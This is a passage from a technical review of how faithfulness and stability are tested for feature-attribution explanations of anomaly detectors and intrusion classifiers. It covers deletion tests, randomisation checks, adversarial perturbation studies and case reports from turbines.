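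*A comprehensive analysis of perturbation methods in explainable AI feature attribution validation* (Šimić, Veas and Sabol, 2025) argues that testers should also delete the features in reverse order, least important first. In one of its examples, a classifier's confidence fell to zero after a single replacement in the most important part of the signal, but it fell almost as fast when the replacements started with the least important part. The replacement values caused the drop regardless of where they were inserted, so the first result was not evidence that the attribution was correct.

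The three-sensor detector shows how much the replacement value, or fill, matters. The table lists the anomaly score for the reading (13, 10, 10) before any replacement and after each one.

| Order of replacement | Fill of 10 | Fill of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| First, second, third sensor | 6, 0, 0, 0 | 6, 16.7, 16.7, 0 |
| Second, third, first sensor | 6, 6, 6, 0 | 6, 12.7, 2.7, 0 |

In a deletion test that replaces deleted readings with 10, the plant's current level, the better order deletes the faulty sensor first, but if the replacement is 15, the plant's long-run average, the better order deletes it last. The replacement value is a baseline, so a deletion test can go wrong in the same way as the integrated gradients it is supposed to check.

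### Removing frequency bands from machine sounds

*A Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness in Explainable AI* (Buck, Cosma and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations of a detector that flags unusual sounds from 14 types of machine, including fans, gearboxes and toy trains. The detector takes in a spectrogram, which shows how loud each frequency is at each moment. A convolutional network compresses the spectrogram into a list of numbers, and the anomaly score is the distance between this list and the lists for normal recordings.

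They split the range from 0 to 8,000 Hz into five equal bands. For each test recording, they set one band to zero and computed

ΔPred = |score of the original − score without the band|

They then averaged each attribution map within each band and calculated the rank correlation between these averages and ΔPred. A correlation of 1 means the attribution rises and falls in the same order as the detector's response.

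| Method | Overall correlation | Lowest for any machine | Highest for any machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.884 | 0.529 (toy drone) | 0.976 (fan) |
| Grad-CAM | 0.536 | −0.253 (toy train) | 0.922 (toy car) |
| Integrated gradients | 0.530 | 0.353 (valve) | 0.949 (grinder) |
| SmoothGrad | 0.400 | 0.090 (bandsaw) | 0.751 (valve) |

Occlusion has an advantage in this test, as Buck and colleagues acknowledge. Both occlusion and the test mask part of the spectrogram and measure the change in output, but occlusion masks small patches and the test masks a whole band. In the three-sensor detector, subtractive occlusion with a baseline of 10 is the same as the first step of a deletion test with a fill of 10, so the two always agree. They would also agree at 15, even though occlusion then ranks the faulty sensor last. The 0.884 is therefore mainly evidence that small masks predict the effect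 of large ones, and even that partly failed for the toy drone. A fairer test would remove the bands in a different way from occlusion.

Buck and colleagues do not make it entirely clear whether they retrained the detector for each removal. In their overview they write that they did, and their table of detection accuracy describes models trained and tested without the band. However, their definition of ΔPred mentions only masking the input, so the correlations probably describe one fixed detector, as a faithfulness test requires. With retraining, ΔPred would compare two different models and show how much information the band contains, not how much the original detector used it.

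They also suggest that a reliable explanation should give little weight to bands whose removal improves detection. On the development machines, removing the highest band raised the AUROC from 0.735 to 0.768. But a band that misleads the detector still influences it, so a faithful explanation should highlight it. ΔPred does this because it counts changes in either direction.

The published p-values are hard to reconcile with the correlations. SmoothGrad's correlation of 0.751 on valves has a p-value of 0.542, while its correlation of 0.090 on bandsaws has a p-value that rounds to zero. Every machine type has 200 test recordings, so the larger correlation should have the smaller p-value. The averages over 14 machines are more trustworthy than the result for any single machine.

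### Altered inputs that the model has never seen

The main objection to deletion tests is that the altered inputs are unlike anything in the training data. No real fan is completely silent between 1,600 and 3,200 Hz, so a classifier's response to a recording with that band deleted may have little to do with how it handles real recordings. The problem is worse for an anomaly detector, because it is designed to respond to unfamiliar inputs.

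Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, measured the effect of the fill on a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans. They compared four ways of removing image patches: very dark values, very bright values, the scan's own minimum, and attention masking. A transformer compares patches with each other, and attention masking needs no fill because it leaves the removed patches out of those comparisons. The table gives the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better, for a random ranking and three explanation methods. Gradient Attention Rollout uses gradients to help follow the transformer's attention weights through its layers, and HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM.

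| Removal | Random ranking | Gradient Attention Rollout | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very dark fill | 0.355 | 0.346 | 0.347 | 0.358 |
| Very bright fill | 0.409 | 0.342 | 0.332 | 0.383 |
| Scan's minimum | 0.476 | 0.327 | 0.323 | 0.388 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

With the dark fill, the explanations were barely distinguishable from a random ranking, and HiResCAM did slightly worse than random. All three methods did clearly better with attention masking, so the same maps can look worthless or useful depending on which is used. The best method also changed, but the margins were small. The classifier was right on only 57% of the 116 test scans, so the ranking of methods may not carry over to better models. Attention masking also works only with transformers.

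Another remedy is to query the model only on inputs that could exist. In *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026) wrote down rules that real network traffic obeys, such as that a maximum can't be smaller than the corresponding mean, and that flags belonging to one protocol must be zero in others. They proved that if an explanation method queries only valid inputs, two models that agree on all valid inputs receive the same explanation. Without this restriction, an explanation can depend on how the model treats traffic that cannot exist. An engineer could write similar rules for a plant, for example that a valve cannot be open and closed at once.

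They then made LIME's random variations obey the rules and compared its faithfulness before and after. Their measure was the correlation between attribution and the change in output when they replaced top-ranked features with their means. It changed sign in 5 of 12 combinations of dataset and model. Applying corresponding restrictions to the other methods changed the ranking for neural networks:

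| Method | Standard version | Rule-based version |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| LIME | 0.28 | −0.07 |

DeepLIFT, like integrated gradients, compares the input with a baseline, but in a single backward pass. Replacing a feature with its mean can break the rules and produce an impossible input, so the measure may favour explanations built from similar inputs, much as band removal favours occlusion. The table therefore does not show that rule-based LIME is less faithful.

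A third option is to take the fill from real data. Mey and Neufeld (2022), in *Explainable AI Algorithms for Vibration Data-based Fault Detection*, adapted LIME to a classifier of motor vibrations by replacing each frequency band with the same band from the opposite class, for example replacing a band from an unbalanced motor with one from a balanced motor. A deletion test for an anomaly detector could take the band from a normal recording in the same way. The combined input may still be unrealistic if the two recordings come from different motor speeds. Matching the rest of the input first, as Mishra and colleagues do, reduces that risk. However, a test that used their procedure would give their attribution method the same advantage that occlusion has.

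### Filling in with the model's own reconstruction

An autoencoder already supplies a more normal-looking version of each input, which can serve as the fill. Elrashid, Deschênes and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Faithful Explanations in Acoustic Anomaly Detection*, used this for sound recordings of an industrial wood planer, in which the anomalies are broken, stuck or unevenly thick boards. If M marks the highlighted parts of the spectrogram x, the altered input is

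x₂ = M · x̂ + (1 − M) · x

and the faithfulness score compares the reconstruction errors before and after:

FF = max( 1 − error(x₂) / error(x), 0 )

A score of 0 means that replacing the highlighted parts did not reduce the error, and 1 means that it removed the error entirely.

Researchers compared a standard autoencoder with a masked one, which learns to fill in random gaps covering 30% of each spectrogram. The masked autoencoder's explanations had higher faithfulness scores with all six attribution methods. Its error map, a plot of the raw errors, scored highest.

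A test built on reconstruction should indeed favour error maps. For a PCA detector, one can prove that

(share of the error in the replaced features) ≤ FF ≤ (twice that share)

The error map selects the features with the largest shares of the error, so no other selection of the same size has a higher guaranteed score. In the three-sensor detector, the first sensor has 67% of the error and a score of 0.89, while each healthy sensor has 17% and a score of 0.22. The inequality may not hold for a non-linear autoencoder, but one would expect the result even if the error map were no better than the other explanations.

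A high FF is also weak evidence of which variable is faulty. In Alcala and Qin's example with one relation among three variables, the third variable is faulty. Replacing it gives an FF of 0.16, while replacing the healthy first variable gives 0.93. The score describes the model correctly, since changing the first variable reduces the error most, but an engineer who used it to diagnose the fault would inspect the wrong sensor.

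The comparison between the two autoencoders has a similar weakness. A model that fills gaps from context may produce more normal-looking replacements, which lower the error further even if the attribution is no better. FF therefore measures the quality of both the repair and the explanation. In one version of the test, Elrashid and colleagues replaced only the one-second segments that overlapped with human annotations. A map is then not penalized for highlighting the wrong seconds, and the faithfulness score partly measures plausibility.

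They separately tested whether the explanations agreed with human listening. For 46 of the 105 anomalous test recordings, they marked the seconds in which an anomaly was clearly audible, leaving out recordings with unclear sounds. They then compared these seconds with those that contained a peak in the attribution, and combined misses and false alarms in an F-score. The best F-score was 0.63 for the masked autoencoder, with a gradient map, and 0.55 for the standard autoencoder, with its error map. They chose the best of six methods and ten thresholds for each model on the same 46 recordings, so both scores are probably somewhat too high.

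The masked autoencoder was slightly worse at detection. Its AUROC was 0.902 against the standard model's 0.916 in a single run, and 0.864 against 0.885 on average over five runs. The difference between the averages is smaller than the spread between runs, which was 0.048 for the masked model and 0.032 for the standard one. The true difference may be larger, because Elrashid and colleagues must have used the test recordings to choose the size and share of the gaps. They chose by AUROC, which ranged from 0.569 to 0.902, and AUROC can't be computed on their validation data, which contain no anomalies.

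### Retraining without the important features

Retraining avoids the problem of unfamiliar fill values because the new model is trained on data that contains them. The tester replaces the highest-ranked features in every training and test example, trains a new model on the altered data, and compares its accuracy with that of a model trained on data with randomly chosen features replaced. According to Poolpol and colleagues, several attribution methods performed about as well as a random ranking in the benchmark that introduced this test.

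The drawback is that retraining produces a different model from the one being explained. Suppose sensor B always reads half of sensor A, and a forecaster uses only A. The correct attribution gives A all the weight. After retraining without A, the new model uses B and predicts equally well, so the test suggests that A did not matter. Duplicated sensors would often cause this error in plants.

Retraining can also let the classifier learn the class from the positions of the removed values, as Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) point out in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*. If an attribution method always marks a pump for one fault type and a valve for another, the retrained classifier can identify the fault from which values are missing, and it stays accurate however much the test removes. Removing the same features from every example avoids this. Schwenke and Atzmueller recommend removing the least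 important features first, because a good ranking should then preserve accuracy for as long as possible, even when some of the remaining inputs are redundant.

Detectors that learn only from normal data have no class accuracy to compare, but one can refit them without a given sensor and check whether the alarm persists. In the three-sensor example, a detector refitted without the first sensor receives readings of 10 and 10 and gives a score of zero. Without the second or third sensor, it receives 13 and 10 and gives 4.5. The score therefore falls by 6, 1.5 and 1.5. These reductions equal the reconstruction-based contributions, which Alcala and Qin's formula gives without refitting.

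*Robust explainer recommendation for time series classification* tests explanations with a group of "referee" classifiers trained separately on the original data. An explanation scores well if replacing the parts of the signal it highlights makes the referees less accurate. This shows whether those parts are informative in general, but the explained model may have used others. The test is therefore closer to measuring root-cause accuracy than faithfulness.

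### Randomising the model

A faithful explanation must depend on what the model has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps do. They computed a map for a trained image classifier, replaced the weights of the layer nearest the output with random numbers, and computed the map again. They continued randomizing layer by layer towards the input, comparing each new map with the original. In a second test, they trained a copy of the network on randomly shuffled labels and compared its maps with those of the network trained on the correct labels.

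Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially when the network's weights were randomized. Maps from guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, did not change even when every weight was random. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that involves no learning. Such maps look convincing because they trace the object in the photograph, but they do not depend on what the classifier has learned.

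Integrated gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of layers had been given random weights, but the rank correlation between the signed maps before and after randomization fell to about zero almost at once. Both methods multiply by the input or by its distance from a baseline, so the image stays visible whatever the weights are.

The same thing can happen with an alarm. With the baseline (10, 10, 10), integrated gradients attribute (6, 0, 0) to the three-sensor alarm. The second and third sensors are at their baseline values, so their attributions would be zero for any model, even an untrained one. The baseline therefore isolates the faulty sensor regardless of what the detector has learned.

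However, a faithful method can also leave the ranking unchanged. Suppose an untrained detector that always reconstructs every reading as 10 replaces the three-sensor detector. The squared errors become (9, 0, 0) instead of (4, 1, 1), and the first sensor still ranks first. Each detector's score is the sum of its squared errors, so using those errors as attributions is faithful to both detectors. The rankings agree because the reading is so unusual that both detectors respond mostly to the same sensor.

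*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later reached a similar conclusion for image classifiers, showing that the test's outcome depends on the images used. In its experiments, each image combined two objects, and one network was trained to classify the first and another to classify the second. Guided backpropagation now highlighted the object each network was trained to classify, and its maps clearly differed from those of a random network. Both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient passed this version of the test, so it gave no reason to prefer either.

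The result also depends on how one randomises the weights, according to *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021). Random weights may make the network's output less smooth and its gradients noisier. A map could then change because of the noise, even if it described the trained network poorly.

Randomisation is therefore best used as a warning. If it leaves a map largely unchanged, an engineer should find out whether the map's structure comes from the model or from the input. A detector trained without labels can't be tested by shuffling them, but one could instead shuffle each sensor's history separately before training. This would destroy the relations between sensors that the detector is supposed to learn.

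### Where the tests disagree

Two large studies of time series classifiers applied several tests to the same models. Löffler, Lai and colleagues (2025) found in *Don't get me wrong* that none of nine attribution methods did best on every measure. Their earlier preprint, *Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022), compares two deletion tests, one that replaces the highest-ranked individual points and one that replaces a continuous stretch around the top-ranked point. Grad-CAM and its combination with guided backpropagation scored highest on the first test but comparatively low on the second.

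Whether to remove individual readings or longer stretches depends on how the plant's detector uses the data and how the model was trained. Removing a single reading may hardly affect a detector that looks for slow drift, while removing a long stretch may erase several unrelated events. In the preprint's experiments, models trained with a little dropout, which switches off random units during training, tended to give better results with individual points. Models trained with penalties on large weights often gave better results with stretches, even among models of similar accuracy.

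Šimić and colleagues tested 11 attribution methods and a random ranking with 23 fills, on five datasets and five kinds of network. For each signal, they deleted segments in both orders and calculated

DDS = Σ_i (L_i − M_i) · ((n − i + 1) / n)³

where M_i is the model's confidence at step i when the most important segments go first, L_i is its confidence when the least important go first, and n is the number of steps. The cubed factor gives the earliest steps the most weight. They combined the average DDS with a measure of how consistently it was positive across signals. On an untrained network, the combined measure stayed below 0.006 for every method and fill, as it should.

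When each gap was filled by repeating the value just before it, feature ablation, a form of occlusion, scored 0.451 on one dataset of engine signals, compared with 0.222 for integrated gradients and 0.009 for a random ranking. When the fill was 100 times larger than any value in the signal, every method scored zero. No fill was best in every case, and the best fill could differ even between two classes in the same dataset. The most reliable fills overall were zero, the signal's mean and a filter that emphasises sharp changes.

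On Wafer, the anomaly detection dataset used by Šimić and colleagues, extreme fills separated important from unimportant segments better than moderate ones, although the results varied a lot between networks. A fill scores well on their measure if it produces a large gap between the two orders, even if the network does not handle the altered signal sensibly. The result therefore does not refute the objection to unrealistic inputs, although it seems to contradict it. The models were also classifiers trained on labelled anomalies. Šimić and colleagues state that their method does not yet work for models without class probabilities, which rules out most of the detectors in plants.

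They ranked the attribution methods by giving more weight to fills that gave the best method a high score. This reduces the influence of useless fills, but it also favours fills that make the tested methods look better than they are. Feature ablation came first overall, and it has the same advantage here as in the experiment by Buck and colleagues. However, it did well with several kinds of fill, so this advantage is unlikely to explain the whole result.

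The table sets the tests side by side. The deletion results from Šimić and colleagues are for convolutional networks only.

| Method | Band removal (Buck and colleagues) | Deletion in both orders (Šimić and colleagues) | Deletion of single points (Löffler and colleagues) | Map after randomising weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion or feature ablation | First of 4 | First of 11 | – | – |
| Grad-CAM | Second | Second | Above average | Changes |
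| Integrated gradients | Third | Third | Below average | Signs change, outline can remain |
| Guided backpropagation | – | Middle | About average | Hardly changes |
| KernelSHAP | – | Last | About average | Changes |

KernelSHAP's results can depend on its settings. Šimić and colleagues ran it on raw signals with the software's default settings. Löffler and colleagues grouped neighbouring points and used 1,000 samples, and it then did about as well as most methods on average, though poorly on one of the engine datasets. Guided backpropagation fails the randomisation test but still places in the middle of a deletion ranking, perhaps because the signal features it traces are often the ones a trained network uses.

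Löffler and colleagues recommend checking deletion and randomisation first and discarding methods that do badly on either, but this would not remove every bad explanation. On one engine dataset, randomly generated maps scored 0.57 in the single-point deletion test, which the researchers consider relatively high. Random maps also pass the randomisation test easily, since they differ every time. Any faithfulness test of a plant detector should therefore include a random ranking, and beating that ranking narrowly is very weak evidence that a method's explanations match the model.

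## How explanations change under small or hostile input changes

If an engineer recomputes an attribution a second after an alarm, the sensor readings will differ slightly, if only because of noise. Such noise can change the explanation without changing the detector's decision, and a ranking that puts a different sensor first each time is hard to act on. An adversary can also choose an input change that alters the explanation, and someone with access to the model can modify it so that its explanations raise no suspicion.

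By 2020, researchers had shown that explanations could be manipulated by changing either the input or the model. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile* (2019), Ghorbani, Abid and Zou showed that barely visible changes to an image could change its saliency map without changing its predicted label. In *Explanations Can Be Manipulated and Geometry Is to Blame* (2019), Dombrowski and colleagues made saliency maps resemble a chosen target and traced the problem to the model's curvature. Heo, Joo and Moon, in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (2019), retrained networks to give misleading maps with little loss of accuracy. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack and colleagues built classifiers that relied on a sensitive attribute, while LIME and SHAP attributed their predictions to other features.

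### Maximum sensitivity

The usual measure of explanation stability is maximum sensitivity, the largest change in the explanation among nearby inputs that receive the same decision:

max sensitivity(x) = max over z of D(φ(x), φ(z)), where ‖x − z‖ ≤ r and z has the same decision as x

Here φ(x) is the list of attributions for input x, D is a distance between two such lists, and r is the radius of the neighbourhood. A lower maximum sensitivity means a more stable explanation. In the three-sensor detector, the gradient changes by at most twice the change in the readings, so its maximum sensitivity for a radius of 0.1 is 0.2.

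*Evaluating Explainable AI for Deep Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection System Alert Classification* (Kalakoti, Bahşi and colleagues, 2025) measured it on 2,000 alerts from a university's security centre, which a recurrent network had sorted into important and irrelevant ones. The table also gives a faithfulness correlation, which compares the attributions of random groups of features with the change in output when baseline values replace them. The centre's analysts chose five features, and the last column gives the share of these that also ranked highly in the explanation.

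| Method | Maximum sensitivity (lower is more stable) | Faithfulness correlation | Agreement with analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.362 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.177 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| SHAP | 0.025 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.0008 | 0.76 | 0.68 |

DeepLIFT did best on all three measures, but a more stable method was not always more faithful. SHAP was about 15 times more stable than LIME but no more faithful, and integrated gradients were twice as stable as LIME but much less faithful.

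The formula doesn't correct for the size of the attributions, so dividing every attribution by 100 would make a method look 100 times more stable without changing any ranking. LIME also draws new random variations on each run, so part of its score may come from sampling. The gap between SHAP and DeepLIFT is hard to interpret too. Kalakoti and colleagues computed SHAP values with the program DeepExplainer, which Arreche and Abdallah (2025) use as their implementation of DeepLIFT in *A Comparative Analysis of DNN-based White-Box Explainable AI Methods in Network Security*. Settings such as the baseline may therefore account for some of the difference.

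Some papers use "stability" in a different sense. Arreche and Abdallah, for example, run each method three times on the same record and count how many top features recur, which doesn't measure how explanations change when the readings change. DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and the related method layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) all had perfect scores, as expected from calculations with little or no randomness.

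### Why a gradient can swing while the score barely moves

A gradient is a slope, and a slope can change quickly where a surface bends sharply. Suppose the score is flat in some direction at the current reading but has curvature κ there. A step of length s then changes the slope and the score by

change in slope = κ · s

change in score = ½ · κ · s²

With a curvature of 1,000 and a step of 0.01, the slope goes from 0 to 10 while the score changes by only 0.05. The shorter the step, the larger the change in slope relative to the change in score.

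Adding the ripple 0.01 · sin(1000 · x₂) to the three-sensor score produces this kind of curvature. At the reading (13, 10, 10), the second sensor's gradient entry is −11.5. If that sensor's reading rises by 0.003, the entry becomes about +7.9, although the score changes by only about 0.001. An engineer would conclude from the first entry that a higher reading lowers the score, and from the second that it raises the score.

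A small input change can also make a decision tree's explanation jump, when the input crosses a split. Curvature isn't the cause, because the tree's output is flat between splits. Suppose a rule raises an alarm if the pressure exceeds 5 or the temperature exceeds 3, and the baseline for both is 0. For a pressure of 10 and a temperature of 2.9, the Shapley values are 1 for pressure and 0 for temperature. If the temperature rises to 3.1, the model's output stays the same, but the Shapley values become 0.5 each because either reading would now be enough to raise the alarm.

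### Noise in traffic from connected devices

In *Beyond Detection Accuracy*, Tolay (2026) tested stability on network traffic from 105 connected household and office devices. Three tree-based models classified records as benign or attack: a single decision tree, a random forest (which averages many trees), and XGBoost (which adds up many small corrections). Tolay explained the results with TreeSHAP, a fast version of SHAP for trees.

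Tolay added noise to nine continuous features in 50 benign and 50 attack records, scaling it to 1% of each feature's interquartile range (the width of the middle half of its values). A noisy copy counted only if the decision stayed the same and the attack probability moved by no more than 0.05. In the table, overlap is the number of features in both top-five lists divided by the number in either, so replacing one feature gives 0.67. Relative change measures how much the attributions changed compared with their size.

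| Model | Top-five overlap | Relative change, benign records | Relative change, attack records | Time for 5,000 explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.87 | 0.05 | 0.28 | 5.6 s |
| Random forest | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 701 s |
| XGBoost | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 1.5 s |

The feature rankings mostly stayed the same under noise. Even for XGBoost, the typical noisy copy changed only one of the top five features. However, attributions changed more for attacks than for benign records in all three models, and six times more in the single tree. Operators mainly read explanations of alarms, so a stability figure averaged over all records can overstate how stable those explanations are.

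Quadrupling the noise, from 0.5% to 2% of the interquartile range, increased XGBoost's average relative change only from 0.17 to 0.22. In a smooth model, the change would have grown roughly fourfold. This suggests that jumps at the splits cause much of the instability, and that slightly reducing sensor noise would not eliminate it. Tolay's acceptance rule may make this increase somewhat smaller, because it discards noisy copies that change the model's output a lot.

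The random forest was the most stable model overall, but its explanations took 476 times as long as XGBoost's. The extra time matters more for a busy network than for a single plant alarm. One random forest explanation took about 0.13 seconds, so explaining five noisy copies as well would add less than a second.

Tolay tried explaining only some records to handle high data volumes. Explaining only predicted attacks saved about half the work on a balanced test set, but left every missed attack unexplained. Tolay then also explained records classified as benign if their predicted attack probability was above a very low threshold. This covered about 95% of the missed attacks and saved 15 to 23% of the work. On the original data, where 95% of records were attacks, the saving fell to 2 or 3%.

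### Changes chosen by an adversary

*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (Rajhans and Khawarev, 2026) tests two attacks on random forests and XGBoost models, using four security datasets. One dataset contains features of phishing web addresses, and the other three contain network traffic. The ZOO attack estimates the model's gradient from its outputs, while Square Attack searches at random. Both could change each feature by up to 0.3 standard deviations.

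Their Explainability Stability Index (ESI) is

ESI = 1 − (average over ε of D(ε) / D(ε_max))

where D(ε) is the average change in the TreeSHAP attributions when the attack may change each feature by up to ε. They describe higher values as more stable.

| Dataset | Random forest, ZOO | XGBoost, ZOO | Random forest, Square Attack | XGBoost, Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 0.287 | 0.111 | 0.230 | 0.117 |
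| UNSW-NB15 | 0.142 | 0.068 | 0.184 | 0.155 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | 0.214 | 0.159 | about 0.105 | about 0.105 |
| HIKARI-2021 | 0.140 | 0.056 | 0.093 | 0.176 |

The random forest scored higher on every dataset under ZOO. When Rajhans and Khawarev repeated the experiment with five random seeds, it scored higher in all five runs on UNSW-NB15, in four on Phishing and HIKARI-2021, and in three on NF-ToN-IoT. The order reversed on HIKARI-2021 under Square Attack.

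ESI measures the shape of the drift, not its size. If attributions change in proportion to the attack's budget, ESI is 0.5 however large the change is. It is lowest when the smallest attack changes the attributions as much as the largest. With the ten budgets that Rajhans and Khawarev tested, the lowest possible value for drift that never decreases as the budget grows is 1/18, or 0.056, which is XGBoost's score on HIKARI-2021. On that dataset, a change of 0.033 standard deviations moved the attributions about as far as one of 0.3. This fits the jumps in Tolay's results, but it doesn't support Rajhans and Khawarev's statement that the drift was "substantial".

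The reported drift on HIKARI-2021 under Square Attack was 0.063 to 0.101 per feature for XGBoost and 0.008 to 0.010 for the random forest. These numbers aren't comparable either, because TreeSHAP explains XGBoost in log-odds and the random forest in probabilities. Dividing each change by the size of the original attributions, as Tolay's measure does, would have avoided both problems.

ESI also includes inputs whose classification changed, and an explanation should change when the decision does. Square Attack, for example, reduced XGBoost's average accuracy to between 0.30 and 0.46. ZOO on XGBoost is a cleaner test because, on the phishing data, it changed the attributions but almost none of the decisions. Average accuracy was 0.980 under attack and 0.981 without it. But ZOO failed because XGBoost's flat output gave it almost no gradient to estimate, so its changes were close to random noise.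 The result is therefore better evidence about how explanations respond to noise than to a capable adversary.

Neither attack was designed to change the explanation. Rajhans and Khawarev acknowledge that the models might rank differently under an attack that was, and such an attack could presumably cause more drift. But their attacks changed features independently and could produce traffic records that no real connection would generate, so the results may exaggerate the danger.

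Both 2026 studies explain classifiers of network or web data. Their figures don't apply directly to a plant, because a detector based on reconstruction error has a different output from a classifier, and plant sensors constrain one another physically.

### Several manipulated components

In plant data, changing several components at once can make the manipulated ones harder to identify. Suppose the true level in the three-sensor system is 10 and two sensors read 3 too high, giving (13, 13, 10). The average is 12 and the squared errors are (1, 1, 4), so the only healthy sensor receives two thirds of the score. The repair that changes the fewest sensors also alters the healthy one, raising its reading to 13.

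Fung and colleagues compared attacks on one component with attacks on several, using explanation windows that started when the manipulation did. The table gives the range of AvgRank across their three neural networks, where lower is better.

| Method | One component | Several components |
|---|---|---|
| Raw error | 0.199–0.224 | 0.265–0.304 |
| Gradient × input | 0.156–0.172 | 0.204–0.245 |
| SHAP | 0.141–0.159 | 0.225–0.243 |
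| LEMNA | 0.067–0.070 | 0.248–0.252 |

Every method did worse with several components, but the decline was clear only for LEMNA. After correcting for multiple tests, Fung and colleagues found a significant difference on all three networks for LEMNA, on one for SHAP, and on none for raw error or the gradient method. LEMNA lost its advantage and ended up level with the other methods.

A small part of the decline is unavoidable, because two components can't both rank first. On SWaT, a perfect ranking gives an average of 0.029 for two targets and 0.020 for one, a difference far too small to explain the results. Differences between the simulated plant and the two real ones may explain more. A fair test would manipulate the same components in the same plant, first separately and then together.

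### Models altered to mislead the explainer

LIME and SHAP query the model with artificial mixtures of feature values, which often differ from real data. Slack and colleagues exploited this difference by building classifiers that used a sensitive attribute for realistic inputs and a harmless feature for artificial ones, so most of the explainer's queries triggered the harmless behaviour.

Arreche and Abdallah adapted this test to three intrusion datasets, using neural networks and explainers that use the network's internals. They first trained a model to rely heavily on one feature, such as connection duration, and all three explainers ranked that feature first every time. They then trained an altered model with an extra feature of random values.

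With the altered model, integrated gradients ranked the original feature first or second around 40% of the time on one dataset. DeepLIFT nearly always ranked it third on another, and LRP ranked it in the top three in less than 10% of cases on the remaining dataset. Arreche and Abdallah conclude that these methods generally resist the alteration better than LIME and SHAP, but advise against using any of them in production yet.

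The comparison favours methods that don't depend on artificial queries, since the alteration targets those queries. It doesn't test resistance to the kind of retraining Heo and colleagues did, which targets gradients. It is also unclear how much the altered model still relied on the original feature for real records. If the model relied on the random feature too, an explanation that ranked that feature highly would have been correct.

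In a plant, the risk comes from anyone who can supply or replace the detector. Testing only the alarms would not reveal such a change, because two scores can raise identical alarms but have different gradients, as in the earlier example.

### Whether instability is the explanation's fault

An explanation can be unstable and still faithful, although researchers often treat instability as a defect of the explanation. In the pressure and temperature rule, the Shapley values jump from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5) because the second condition has become true, and an explanation that stayed at (1, 0) would miss this change. Likewise, the gradient explanation of the rippled score changes sign because the slope of the score does.

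Stability alone is also easy to achieve, since a program that attributed every alarm to the second sensor would have a maximum sensitivity of zero. Tolay similarly points out that a stable attribution doesn't prove that the model relies on causally relevant features. Guided backpropagation is a real example, since its maps barely changed when researchers randomised the weights of the layers nearest the output.

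When an explanation is unstable, it is more useful to test how the model responds to changes large enough to matter. With the rippled score, lowering the first sensor's reading by 3 brings the score almost to zero both before and after the tiny change in the second sensor. The detector's useful behaviour is therefore stable, and the plain gradient describes a detail smaller than any realistic sensor noise. If the effects of larger changes also vary from one moment to the next, the detector itself is erratic, and replacing the explanation method would only hide the problem.

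### Defences and what they cost

SmoothGrad with noise much wider than the ripple would bring the second sensor's entry for the rippled score back to about −2, but with 50 noisy copies the result would still typically be off by about 1. In Fung and colleagues' simplified benchmark on plant data, SmoothGrad did not beat the plain gradient method in any of nine combinations of network and dataset. Averaging also describes a smoothed version of the detector, so it can hide a sharp bend that affects the alarm.

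Dombrowski and colleagues smoothed the network by replacing the sharp corners of its ReLU units with curves. This limits how fast the gradient can change, but the explanation then describes a slightly different model from the one raising alarms, unless the plant uses the smoothed network for both. Adversarial training makes saliency maps steadier under noise but can make them change more relative to changes in the model's output. Rajhans and Khawarev also retrained their tree models on attacked examples, but measured only the effect on predictions.

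Restricting an explainer to valid inputs, as El-Mahmoud and colleagues did for network traffic, helps against altered models because the explainer then uses no artificial inputs that the model could process differently. This protection depends on an accurate description of valid inputs, and a plant's normal records may not cover every legitimate combination of readings. Comparing the installed model file with an approved copy is simpler, but it doesn't help if the approved copy was already altered.

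An engineer can also add noise matched to the real sensors to several copies of the alarm window, explain each copy, and show the operator how often each sensor stays near the top of the ranking. This takes little extra work and separates stable rankings from accidental ones. It does not protect against an attacker who has falsified several readings consistently, because every noisy copy would be based on the same false values.

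## Case reports from plants and audits of industrial detectors

A case report describes what happened when someone explained a detector's output on particular equipment. It can show that a method was useful at least once, but not how often the method misleads, because that would require counting every explained alarm. In the reports below, the method's developers chose the cases. Even a few randomly chosen cases would prove little, since a method that is right half the time will get two out of two right a quarter of the time.

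All the plant reports below analyse stored records. None follows operators who received explanations while a fault was still developing.

### Turbines, heating and cooling

Roelofs and colleagues first tested ARCANA, their method of sparse repairs for autoencoders, on turbine data with a known fault in the wind-speed sensor. The sensor's reading was far off, but many other measurements also had large reconstruction errors, which made the raw errors hard to interpret. ARCANA gave the wind-speed sensor much more importance than any other measurement. According to Cummins and colleagues, the measurement that ARCANA ranked first also had the largest error. If so, the raw errors would have led an engineer to the same sensor, and ARCANA's advantage was that it made the sensor stand out more clearly.

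Roelofs and colleagues then discussed two cases from offshore turbines. Cummins and colleagues report that ARCANA could highlight sensors relevant to a known anomaly even when those sensors did not show up in the reconstruction error. The researchers judged relevance themselves and already knew what had gone wrong, which makes a match easier to find. If a bearing fails, for example, its temperature, the oil temperature and the power output could all seem relevant. Both cases were real faults, so they don't test how ARCANA handles a false alarm, when it would still point to some sensor on a healthy turbine.

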